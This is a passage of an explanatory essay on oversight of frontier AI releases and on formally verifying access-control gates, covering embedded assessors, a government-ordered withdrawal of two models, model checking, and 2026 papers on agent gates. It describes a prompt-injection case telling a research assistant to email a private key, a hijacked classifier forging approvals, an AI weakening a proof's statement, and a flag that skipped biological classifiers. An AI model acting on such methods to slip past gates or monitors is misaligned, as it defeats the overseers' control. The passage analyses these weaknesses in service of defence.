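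Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a strong argument that a model is safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi raises a similar objection, that Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is strong. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the decision to proceed relies heavily on comparing the model's risk with the risk other companies' models already pose. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve its choice of external reviewers. It has also expanded the channels for staff to report breaches of the policy. These changes make bad decisions easier to discover, but they don't let outside reviewers stop them.

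In November, OpenAI went further in one respect by agreeing to let staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work as "embedded assessors". Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether a model could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

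In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". But a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a more basic limit is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

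Outside auditors may begin monitoring model safety in 2027. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

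The pledges are voluntary, although President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). They set no deadline for the audits and don't give auditors the power to block or withdraw a model. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid causing the company too much trouble. Common standards would help reduce this conflict of interest, and OpenAI supports a California bill, AB 1405, that would set such standards for AI auditors.

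### A government withdraws two models

For a while in June 2026, the power to withdraw a model lay outside the company that developed it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that it did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

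Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments.

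The episode shows that a state can make a company withdraw its best product within hours, whatever the company's management thinks, which no auditor or embedded assessor can do.

When the gate can't single out the people an order covers, withdrawing a model can also cut off other users. The model's users in the United States lost access because of a rule about foreigners. A gate that recorded nationality could have limited the withdrawal to the people the order named, but every user would then have had to prove their nationality.

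The government also combined powers that SAGE would separate. The same department decided what was unacceptable, ordered the withdrawal and chose when the models could return. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the department did not publish the order. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare the department's reasons with the evidence. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). A release manifest would suit such a process, because the government could name the condition the model had failed and the company could show when it had met that condition.

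### Emergency overrides

An emergency is a poor time to wait for a second signature. Suppose three people are on call, and each has an independent 80% chance of answering within five minutes. If any one of them may withdraw the model, the chance that somebody can do so in time is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

If two must agree, it is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The two-person rule would fail in about one emergency in ten, compared with one in 125 for the other rule.

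It makes sense to let one person withdraw a model but require two to restore it. A mistaken withdrawal causes an outage, which is expensive but usually reversible, whereas a mistaken restoration could give the public a tool for breaking into other people's computers. SAGE's limits on its controller follow a similar pattern.

A person who can withdraw a model alone can still do damage, for example by switching it off to help an attacker while defenders are relying on it. Restoring the model should therefore be quick as well, with people on call to approve the restoration who did not order the withdrawal.

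Some emergencies call for looser access controls. For example, a hospital under attack might need a security firm that the access office hasn't finished vetting. Two people from a reserve list could grant the firm access that ends automatically after 24 hours, and the board committee would receive a record of who agreed and why. Without the time limit, overrides could become routine without anyone noticing. OpenAI's management has broader power, because it can reject the advisory group's recommendations even when there is no emergency.

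### Power over who gets the model

Controls on a capable model also give power to whoever operates them. A company could refuse access to a competitor or a critic and call it a safety decision. A government could use its control over a company's most valuable product to make the company cooperate on something unrelated. Thezvi raises this worry about letting officials judge whether a safety argument is good enough, while also criticising Anthropic for judging its own.

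Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition helps prevent power from concentrating in one organisation, according to People Matters. Competition does give customers refused by one company somewhere else to go. But it also pressures every developer to release models sooner, and it offers little protection against a government that can restrict several companies at once. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

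Adding more independent approvers makes a wrongful release harder, but it also gives more people the chance to block a release for reasons of their own. A veto therefore needs limits too, such as a requirement for written reasons, an expiry date and a right of appeal to somebody who wasn't involved. When a veto expired, officials who wanted to keep the model out of service would have to justify it again.

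### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from releases that management wanted and safety staff opposed. If the staff usually prevailed, that would support separating the roles within the company. If management usually overruled them, the case for giving outsiders the decision would be much stronger. An auditor would need to see every recommendation and final decision, including those that never became public. For Astra, the auditor could ask who first proposed shelving the model and whether anyone senior objected.

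The dates of rule changes are also evidence of whether the roles are separate. If a company tends to raise a risk limit soon after a model exceeds it, the power to set policy and the power to admit models are not separate in practice, even if the organisation chart divides them.

Some of this evidence may come from a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to start in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect release decisions. The auditors hired under the accord could add evidence by recording which serious problems the internal team had already reported, which it had missed, and which management had ignored. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident only while preparing material for METR, which suggests that expecting an outside reader can improve a company's own search.

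A short record with no overrulings would be weak evidence that management rarely overrules safety staff. Even if management had accepted their advice in all 30 disputed decisions, the true rate of overruling could still be almost one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. Disputes over major releases are probably rare enough that a single company would take years to reach 30.

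## What can be proved about an access-control design

The access office can easily look up whether a contractor may query the full version of the flaw-finding model today. It is harder to find out whether some series of permitted steps could give the contractor that right next month. The answer depends on every rule for granting, passing on and removing access, and on every order in which people might use those rules.

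Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every set of access rules, whether a given right can ever reach the wrong person.

### Why no program can check every design

Their version of the access matrix has fixed lists of rights and commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it. Owners are supposed to grant rights, so asking whether a right can leak is useful only after removing trusted people from the matrix.

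The proof uses a Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. No program can tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state, which is a form of the halting problem. Harrison and colleagues showed how to write access rules that imitate any such machine:

- Each tape cell the machine has visited becomes a user. Each user owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
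- If a cell holds the symbol X, its user has a right called X over itself.
- The user at the machine's current position also has a right named after the machine's current state.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command.

Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z, and the machine is at the second cell in state q. One of its rules is that if it reads X in state q, it writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command changes the users' rights over themselves like this:

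| User | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W, p |
| 2 | X, q | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y |
| 4 | Z | Z |

If the machine moves past the last user, the command creates another user. The matrix therefore goes through the same steps as the machine, and the right named after the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always tell whether a right can leak could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

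### Restricting the design

Despite the proof, it is still possible to show that a particular design is safe, or to write a program that checks a restricted class of designs. Harrison and colleagues found one such class, in which each command makes only a single change. Such a command can't create a user and give it a right at the same time. Any rights that several new users might collect could go to one new user instead, so the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right has a limited length, and a program can try every sequence up to that length.

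Thirty years later, *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) showed that that argument wrongly ignored commands that remove rights. Removing a right and granting it again counts as a leak under the original definition. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the problem is still decidable. But few real systems fit the restriction of one change per command, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two.

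Another restriction is to forbid the creation of users and objects. The number of possible matrices is then finite, but it can still be enormous. The small matrix at the start of this subject had five domains, four objects and four kinds of right, which makes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 yes-or-no entries and

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible matrices

A computer that examined a billion of these matrices every second would need about 38 million years to examine them all. Most of them could never arise, and good tools skip those, but Harrison and colleagues showed that there is probably no fast method that works for every system of this kind.

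The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system with better restrictions, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented, also in 1976. The time needed to decide the question for this system grows only in proportion to the system's size. Designers should therefore choose a restricted design before trying to verify it. For example, a developer could fix the list of roles and forbid any rule that creates new rules.

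An auditor can leave the design unrestricted and ask only which permissions might combine, which is a cruder question. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, does this for groups of AI agents. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if their combined permissions span enough of the organisation and either they can communicate or the first can write something that the second reads. He then follows the arrows to find these possible combinations. The search always finishes, but it can raise false alarms, because an arrow doesn't mean that one agent would influence the other.

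### Model checking: a version with three stages

In *model checking*, a computer searches every state that a described system can reach for one that breaks an *invariant*, a statement that must always be true.

Take a version of the flaw-finding model with a measured cyberattack risk of 0.04. It can be offline, approved or live. The risk limit can be 0.03 or 0.05. At the start the version is offline, and the policy office has set the limit to 0.03. There are three rules:

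- The policy office may change the limit. Any change takes the version offline and cancels its approval.
- The release team may approve an offline version if its risk is at or below the limit.
- The release team may make an approved version live.

The invariant is that a live version is always approved. For this to be worth proving, "approved" has to mean that the version's risk is at or below the limit the policy office last set. Two limits and three stages make six states:

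| Limit | Offline | Approved | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Start | Unreachable | Unreachable |
| 0.05 | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |

At the start the release team can do nothing, because the version's value of 0.04 is above the limit of 0.03. If the policy office raises the limit to 0.05, the team can approve the version and then make it live. If the office lowers the limit again, the version goes offline. The version can therefore be live only while the limit is 0.05, which the policy office chose, so the invariant holds.

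Now let the release team change the limit as well. The shortest sequence that breaks the invariant has three steps:

1. The team raises the limit to 0.05.
2. The team approves the version.
3. The team makes it live.

The version is now live with a risk of 0.04, although the policy office set the limit at 0.03. No shorter sequence works, because the version can't go live without approval and can't get approval until the limit rises.

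Model checkers are also good at finding honest mistakes. Suppose the roles are separate again, but the designer forgot to include a rule that cancels approvals when the limit changes. The office raises the limit to 0.05, the team approves the version, the office lowers the limit, and the team uses the old approval to make the version live. Everyone has stayed within their role, but the invariant is still false after these four steps.

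The result applies only to the description, and only at the size the computer searched. With 40 versions sharing one limit, the description has 2 × 3⁴⁰ states, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁹. Engineers therefore often check a few versions and assume that more would behave the same way.

### Theorem proving: designs of any size

In *theorem proving*, a person or an AI writes a proof and a computer checks every step. One proof can cover any number of versions and any limits. The proof usually shows that the invariant is true at the start and that no step the design permits can make it false.

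In the example, this doesn't work at first. If the version is approved, its risk is 0.04 and the limit is 0.03, the invariant is true because the version isn't live. But the team's next step could make the version live and the invariant false. The model checker showed that the version can't reach that state. A proof has to rule the state out with the stronger statement that the risk of any approved *or* live version is at or below the policy office's limit.

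The stronger statement is true at the start, when the version is offline. Changing the limit takes the version offline, so it can't make the statement false. Approval includes a risk check, and going live changes neither the risk nor the limit. The statement is therefore always true, and so is the original invariant.

This proof covers only the design. An engineer could still make a mistake when implementing it, such as comparing the risk with an old copy of the limit. A further proof can show that the code does what the design requires, but that usually takes much more work.

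### Policy analysis: every possible request

*Policy analysis* is a way to answer questions about a set of access rules, such as whether a rewritten version lets in the same people. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses in its products for writing such rules. Its example is a to-do list application in which interns may not create lists.

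Suppose a programmer rewrites that rule. The analysis tool builds a logical formula that is true of a request if only one set of rules, old or new, allows it. A solver, which is another program, then searches for such a request. For one rewrite in the example, such a request exists, because an intern could see the lists they own under the old rules but not under the new ones. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the two sets of rules are equivalent. In tests on three applications, building and solving a formula took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

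Cedar can do this because its designers restricted the language so that the analysis always finishes and gives the correct answer. The language has no general loops, and evaluating a rule can't change anything else. The analysis also examines a fixed set of rules, so it doesn't have to consider every change people might later make to them, the requirement that made the 1976 problem impossible to solve.

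A developer could use such a tool to check that no contractor can ever query the full version about anything except the payment system. The tool can't verify the data that the rules rely on. If the access office has listed an impostor as a vetted firm, the analysis will still correctly show that only listed firms get in.

### seL4's proofs and their assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that keeps other programs apart. It is about as close as anyone has come to the small, fully analysed mechanism that Anderson wanted in 1972. Its developers proved that its code, written in the C language, does exactly what its specification requires. On some processors, they also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other proofs establish that a program can't change data without authorisation or learn another program's secrets.

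The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of proved code since it completed the main proof in 2009. Since then, people have found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, and others in unproved versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version. This is good evidence that the proofs made a difference, because the same project produced both the proved and the unproved code.

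seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what could still go wrong. The main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code for ARM processors are correct, along with a similar amount for each other type of processor.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into the right initial state.
- The hardware works as its description says, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory either are absent or behave properly.
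- For the proof about secrets, nobody learns anything from how long an operation takes.

This list is a good place for an attacker to start. Direct memory access is a particular problem for AI, because AI chips normally use it to exchange data with the host computer. A gate that relied on seL4 would need verified drivers for those chips. The Australian research centre NICTA (2013) turned off direct memory access altogether for its proof about information leaks in seL4.

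Even so, a short list of assumptions is much easier to review than a whole operating system.

### Cedar's proofs and bugs

Amazon's engineers used a less laborious method for Cedar, a language for writing access policies. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how they wrote a simple model of the language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They then wrote the production version separately in Rust and tested whether the two agreed. The model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714, while the production parser, evaluator, authoriser and validator have 15,693.

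The proofs establish that Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding something always overrides one permitting it. The order of the rules makes no difference. The proofs also cover the validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating that rule can't fail from errors such as comparing a user with a number.

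Trying to prove all this exposed four bugs in the validator. One would have made it run forever on certain inputs. Automated tests had missed that bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

Testing found another 21 bugs. A program generated millions of random rules and requests every day, ran them through both the model and the production code, and reported any disagreement. Comparisons like this found ten of the bugs, and tests of other properties found the rest. In one case, the production code accepted internet addresses containing base-8 numbers, which the model rejected. Some of the mistakes were in the model, which rejected a valid way of writing certain addresses.

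Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. The most worrying was in the production code for the "in" operation, which determines, for example, whether a user belongs to a team. The proofs didn't rule out such a mistake because nobody had proved that the production code matched the model. The engineers considered proving that too, but thought the tools for verifying Rust weren't ready and code generated from Lean would be hard to maintain.

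### Amazon's authorisation engine

AWS has formally verified the code itself for its main authorisation engine, which decides whether to allow each request to more than 200 cloud services, about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes the four-year effort to replace the engine with a verified version that behaves the same way.

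They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a language designed for proofs. It has 2,751 lines of working code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof, more than four times as many. They also proved 52 statements about the specification itself, including that a rule denying access overrides any rule allowing it. A special compiler then turned the engine into ordinary Java. They tested the compiler but didn't prove it correct.

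Before switching over, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, compared the decisions, and found seven mismatches. The new code matched its specification and the proofs were valid, but all seven mismatches came from errors or gaps in how the specification described the old engine. For example, the team had decided to ignore milliseconds in dates and times, but the old engine took them into account, so the two engines sometimes gave different answers.

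After corrections, the two engines gave the same answers on 10¹⁵ real requests. AWS deployed the new engine in 2024 without incident, and it was about three times as fast as the old one. Engineers could optimise it more boldly because they could prove that a faster version gave the same answers.

The proofs took a lot of work to maintain, though. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to it. Repairs delayed some deployments by up to 14 days, until the team rewrote the most fragile proofs.

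Unlike AWS, a developer building a new gate for an AI model would also have no old engine with ten years of accepted behaviour to compare it with, so mistakes in the specification would be harder to find.

### Where verified systems have failed

The best evidence about what goes wrong comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. A large gate has a similar problem, since every server needs to know that a customer has lost access or that a single-use approval has already been used.

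Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It didn't guarantee that a duplicated request would run only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An incompatible library could make the tools accept incorrect programs |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disks | 11 | A client could hide an extra command inside a request |
| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

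One server crashed because its programmers had assumed that a single read from the network would always return a whole request, when sometimes only part of it had arrived. The proof made the same assumption, so it was correct but didn't apply when a request arrived in parts.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for mistakes in the protocols. They found none, which is impressive because such protocols are notoriously difficult and mature unverified systems have many bugs in theirs. All three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is little guide to how many commercial software would have. The location of the bugs is more informative, because they were in components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code, few enough to test thoroughly. The researchers built a set of tests that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

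Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes a similar point about software based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. The company argues that the software is only as reliable as the assumptions of its programmers, whether people or language models.

The most important assumption about a gate is that every request passes through it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for issuing grants don't ensure that this holds or that the software receiving a grant will carry out the approved action faithfully. A developer has to check both in the running system.

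### Proofs written by AI

By late 2026, AI could write machine-checked proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Proofs about access control tend to be long and tedious rather than deep, so writing them no longer requires years of work by a team of specialists.

Amazon's engine gives a rough idea of how much effort AI could save. The team split its effort evenly between three jobs: writing the specification, code and proofs; building the compiler; and testing. If AI had done all of the first job, two-thirds of the work would have remained. AI can also write compilers and tests, so the real saving could be much larger. But the team spent 2023 comparing the engines on live traffic, and writing proofs faster wouldn't have made that traffic arrive sooner.

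Faster maintenance may matter more. If AI can repair broken proofs overnight, a developer can keep them up to date for a gate that changes every week, which would have been impractical with delays of up to 14 days.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checking program rejects any invalid step. However, the program doesn't check whether the proved statement is the one the developer needs. In the three-stage example, suppose the developer asked for a proof that every live version had previously been in the approved stage. This is true even when the release team can raise its own limit, so the checker would accept an AI's proof of it, but the developer would still have no protection against the release team.

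An AI could also make a proof easier by weakening the statement or adding a convenient assumption. The argument for having different parties control policy and admission therefore applies to proofs too. Whoever writes the proof, whether a person or an AI, shouldn't be able to change the statement or the list of assumptions without somebody else's approval. People can review these more easily than the whole proof, since Cedar's model is about a tenth as long as the production code it describes.

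Reviewers can also test a statement by adding a flaw to the design. For example, if they give the release team control of the limit and the proof still works, the statement is too weak.

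## What has been proved about gates on AI systems

Four designs from 2026 apply these methods to AI systems. SAGE controls releases and answers, while the other three control the actions of agents. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a gate that gives each requested action a risk score based partly on the agent's earlier requests. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires a single-use token for every action by an agent that can change its own rules. Santos-Grueiro also proved several properties of the system that catches approvals withdrawn at the last moment.

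| Work | Tool | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eslamimehr | PRISM | 9 states and 13 transitions; 8 states and 11 transitions | No disclosure without authorisation, and no live version without a valid manifest |
| Fernandez | TLA+ | 3,147,864 states | The gate eventually refuses an agent that floods it with requests |
| Soni | Purpose-built checker | 291 states | No action without a matching token |
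| Santos-Grueiro | Lean | 139 theorems | No change without a complete, current approval |

PRISM is a model checker for systems in which some steps are random. TLA+ is a language for describing a system's states and steps, which a model checker can search. All four works concern prototypes, open-source software or designs on paper, not the gates that Anthropic or OpenAI use.

### The authorisation cut

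In SAGE, a classifier can't report a user to anyone outside the company. Eslamimehr's *authorisation-cut theorem* makes this precise. Let A be the set of states in which the system holds a valid authorisation token, and N the set of all other states. The theorem has three conditions:

- The system starts in N.
- Every state in which it discloses something to an outsider is in A.
- No action by a classifier or the policy engine has any chance of taking the system from N to A.

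If all three hold, those components have zero probability of reaching a disclosure by themselves.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The system starts in N, and if it is in N after some number of steps, the next action by one of these components keeps it in N. Every disclosure is in A, so these components never reach one.

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the condition on actions. A developer has to establish that condition for everything the real components can do, including things nobody intended. Suppose the classifier writes its notes to the same queue from which the authorisation service reads approvals. A hijacked classifier could then write a fake approval, and the condition would be false even though the design shows no connection between the classifier and the service.

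Eslamimehr used PRISM to check a description with nine states, including "scored", "refusal" and "review", and found that no path in it leads to an unauthorised disclosure. A second description covers the release cycle. In it, a version is live only if it meets every prerequisite, a breach leads directly to containment or rollback, and a version leaves service once its manifest expires or changes.

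PRISM also gave a probability of 0.02 for an unsafe answer. This is the product of two branch probabilities, 0.50 and 0.04, which Eslamimehr chose as illustrations and did not measure on any model. With 0.10 in place of 0.04, the result would have been 0.05.

The yes-or-no results hold for every choice of probabilities from 0 to 1. An unauthorised disclosure is impossible because no transition leads to it, and changing the probabilities of the existing transitions can't create one. With so few transitions, a careful reader could confirm these results by hand, but PRISM lets a team repeat the check whenever it changes the description.

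SAGE's design also includes a monitor for the running service, which gives one of three verdicts on each rule: satisfied, violated or undecided. For example, a rule might require the service to restrict or withdraw a version within five steps of any breach. The monitor reports a violation if five steps pass without a response. Otherwise the verdict is undecided, even after a prompt response, because another breach could still come, so the monitor can never establish that the service will always follow such a rule.

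### How much a search covers

Fernandez's gate gives each request a score by adding up points. In the checked version, an administrative action adds 60 points and a sensitive resource adds 15, so a request with both scores at least 75. The gate refuses requests that score 70 or more, sends those from 40 to 69 to a person, and approves the rest. Frequent requests add points, and after three refusals in ten minutes the gate refuses everything from that agent for a while.

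A model checker needs limits on everything that could grow, so the check covered one agent and at most seven logged requests. It searched all 3,147,864 states in 47 minutes. Eleven invariants held in every state, including that the gate refuses every request from an agent in its waiting period. The checker also confirmed that the gate eventually refuses a flooding agent, provided that time keeps passing and the gate keeps processing requests.

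A second agent makes the search much larger. With two agents and up to 11 logged requests, the checker examined 4.29 billion states in 10.5 hours and found no violation before it filled the disk and stopped. The unexamined states might contain a violation, so the run is good evidence, but not proof, that none exists within those limits.

A smaller search with two agents did finish. All eleven invariants held, but the checker reported that a flooding agent might escape refusal. Fernandez attributes this to the description's log, which had room for only six requests. Two agents could fill it with three each, and neither would reach the four that trigger a refusal. The explanation is plausible, but the checker ran out of memory before it could show the sequence of steps.

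Fernandez deliberately avoids the term "formally verified". The description leaves out the parts of the score that depend on a request's context and the agent's history. It also covers scoring rules that the current protocol has replaced.

Santos-Grueiro's theorems have no such size limits, because Lean checks a general argument instead of searching. The main theorem covers sequences of any length in which owners may withdraw approvals or change resources at any time. If every change goes through the protected service, which checks the approval and writes the change in one uninterruptible step, then every change in the service's log had a complete and current approval when it took effect.

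Another theorem covers the case where approvals and resources are on different services, so a reservation still works for a while after the owner withdraws approval. If the reservation lasts for τ and both services' clocks are within ε of a common time, the change happens at most τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds.

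### Showing that a check can fail

Soni also gives the checker broken designs that it has to reject. The sound design has three invariants: no action happens without a matching, unexpired token; an agent does nothing after its supervisor has stopped it; and no token works twice. Each broken design violates one invariant, and the checker found the shortest sequences that lead to these violations, which have four, eight and five steps. The software's tests require these findings, so a bug that made the checker approve every design would cause a test to fail.

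Fernandez adds an invariant that the gate must refuse at least one possible request. This guards against a different kind of empty result, in which the gate approves everything.

Of Santos-Grueiro's 139 theorems, 31 are the paper's stated results, 88 are supporting steps, and 20 are counterexamples that show where a guarantee stops holding. In one counterexample, a program bypasses the protected service and writes to the resource, so a change takes effect without approval. In another, the policy leaves out a relevant fact, and the service permits a forbidden change even though it checks and writes in a single step. In a third, two approvals share an identifier, and the service can combine parts of both into a permission that nobody gave. Developers can use the counterexamples as a checklist for real systems.

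### Six claims that a proof might seem to cover

If the developer of the flaw-finding model announced that its gate had been proved safe, customers might believe six different things:

| Claim | Proof | Testing | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design has no forbidden path | Best support | Can find a path but not rule one out | Can check that the description is realistic |
| The code matches the design | Possible, but laborious | Good partial support | Can check that the tested code is the code in use |
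| The policy says what its authors meant | Can only work out its consequences | Can reveal surprising decisions | Can compare the rules with the authors' intentions |
| The classifiers are accurate | No | Best support, for the attacks tried | Can check that the tests were fair |
| Keys and people behave as assumed | Can only show what follows if they do | Drills help | Best support |
| No route exists outside the description | No | Can find routes | Best support, together with traffic counts |

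All four works support the claim about the design, but their evidence that the code matches the design is weaker. Fernandez compares the code with the design using 73 signed test cases and five longer sequences, which run after every code change. One sequence checks that the extra points for repeating a request first appear on the fourth request. The gate is supposed to score each request before counting it, and a program that counted first would add the points one request too early.

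Soni takes records of what the software did and replays them through the description. If the description doesn't allow a step, the new version of the software fails its tests. One million synthetic records passed, and a handmade record of a bypass correctly failed. Because the million records were synthetic, they are better evidence that the replay works than that the software behaves correctly in real use.

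Santos-Grueiro's tests show how code can fail to meet a theorem's conditions. The theorems require each approval to name the exact change it covers. When approvals in three test services contained only an approval number, the protected service accepted an approval for one change as permission for another. Adding the full change to each signed approval fixed this and took 30 lines of code. Two other prototypes, which keep approvals on a separate service, still don't meet one condition of the strongest theorem.

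Mistakes in a policy are harder to catch, because a program has no access to what the policy's writers intended. Fernandez found one by experiment. Under the older scoring rules, 11 harmless reads of public data within a minute added 20 points to the agent's next request, even if that request was a money transfer. A transfer that should have scored 50 and been sent to a person scored 70 instead, and the gate refused it. None of the eleven invariants ruled this out, so the search could not have reported it. The current rules count each kind of request separately.

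Proving that a classifier is accurate requires an exact definition of a dangerous request, which nobody has. Testing can estimate the miss rate. If a classifier caught all of 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, its miss rate on similar requests would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose their requests at random. Eslamimehr uses a statistical method to set thresholds with a guaranteed average error, but the guarantee no longer holds when new requests stop resembling the old ones.

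The proofs about tokens hold whether or not the scores are right. If Soni's scoring program rated every action as harmless, the agent would get a token for each one, and all three invariants would still hold.

Proofs about keys also depend on how people behave. Eslamimehr proved that an attacker who swaps the policy tied to a signed record for a different one must forge a signature or find two policies with the same hash. The proof assumes that the keys are safe, and SAGE's threat model excludes attackers who trick authorised people. The developer could test its approvers by sending them a release manifest with a false entry and seeing who signs it. An auditor could check who actually holds the keys.

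### Proving the shell and not the model

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a developer can get firm guarantees without understanding the model. A model receives its rules and any untrusted text in the same input, so training can make attacks succeed less often but can't rule them out. They surround the model with a small program that follows fixed rules. The model may only propose actions from a fixed list, the program allows or denies each one, and a separate component carries out those it allows.

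An AI research assistant might read a paper with hidden text that tells it to email a private key to an attacker. Even if the model follows this instruction, the program that checks its actions denies the email, because the key is labeled confidential and the rules bar confidential material from outgoing email. The theorem is that nothing the model writes can cause a denied action to happen, provided that the program applies its rules correctly and every action passes through it.

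This argument is strongest when the rules depend on exact facts. The account and the tool determine whether a member of the public may run code on the test machine, and one bit determines whether a private expert may run in a masked model. But to decide whether an answer contains a working exploit, the program has to consult a classifier, because the decision depends on what the text means. A developer can prove that the program always consults the classifier and applies the threshold, but if the classifier misses one dangerous request in 1,000, the program still releases the answer to it.

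Labels on data have a related problem, because once a model has read a confidential file, anything it writes might reveal some of the contents. A cautious program would treat all the model's later output as confidential and block harmless emails too. Bhattarai and Vu would let people remove the label, with each removal recorded. They aim to block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but have not reported any tests. They accept that their program can't stop someone who is allowed to send email from sending a harmful one.

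Sceptics can reply that failures happen in the parts a proof leaves out, as they did in the verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined. In one of Fernandez's experiments, a gate refused 7 of 20 test requests and sent another 7 to a person. When a filter placed ahead of the gate removed the details that indicated risk, the gate approved all 20, even though it was working as designed. Someone who saw only those approvals might have concluded that the agents were behaving well. When Fernandez put signs of risk back into the requests, in 60 variations, the gate refused every one.

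Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws. By the paper's classification, 14 of the repairs check something that every policy in its system must include, such as whether an approval covers a command's arguments. A correctly built shell would probably have prevented those flaws. The other three repairs check facts that the policy's author has to remember to list, such as whether anyone has rewritten an approved script, so a proof would not have helped if the author forgot them.

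### Would a proof have caught the flag?

The flag that let contractors' requests skip Anthropic's biological classifiers is a harder test of the proponents' case. Suppose engineers had written a simple description of the service in which a request arrives, the classifiers score it, and the service releases or withholds the answer. A model checker would confirm the invariant that every released answer has a score. The contractors' requests would still have gone through without one, because the description leaves out the flag.

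If the description had included the flag, it would have had a transition straight from arrival to release, and the checker would have found the violation. But Anthropic had created the flag for internal use, and engineers who knew about it might well have weakened the invariant to require a score for every released answer unless the request carried the flag. The contractors' requests did carry it, so the weaker invariant would have been true. For the checker to catch the mistake, the description also needed to include the contractors' platforms and a rule about who may use the flag.

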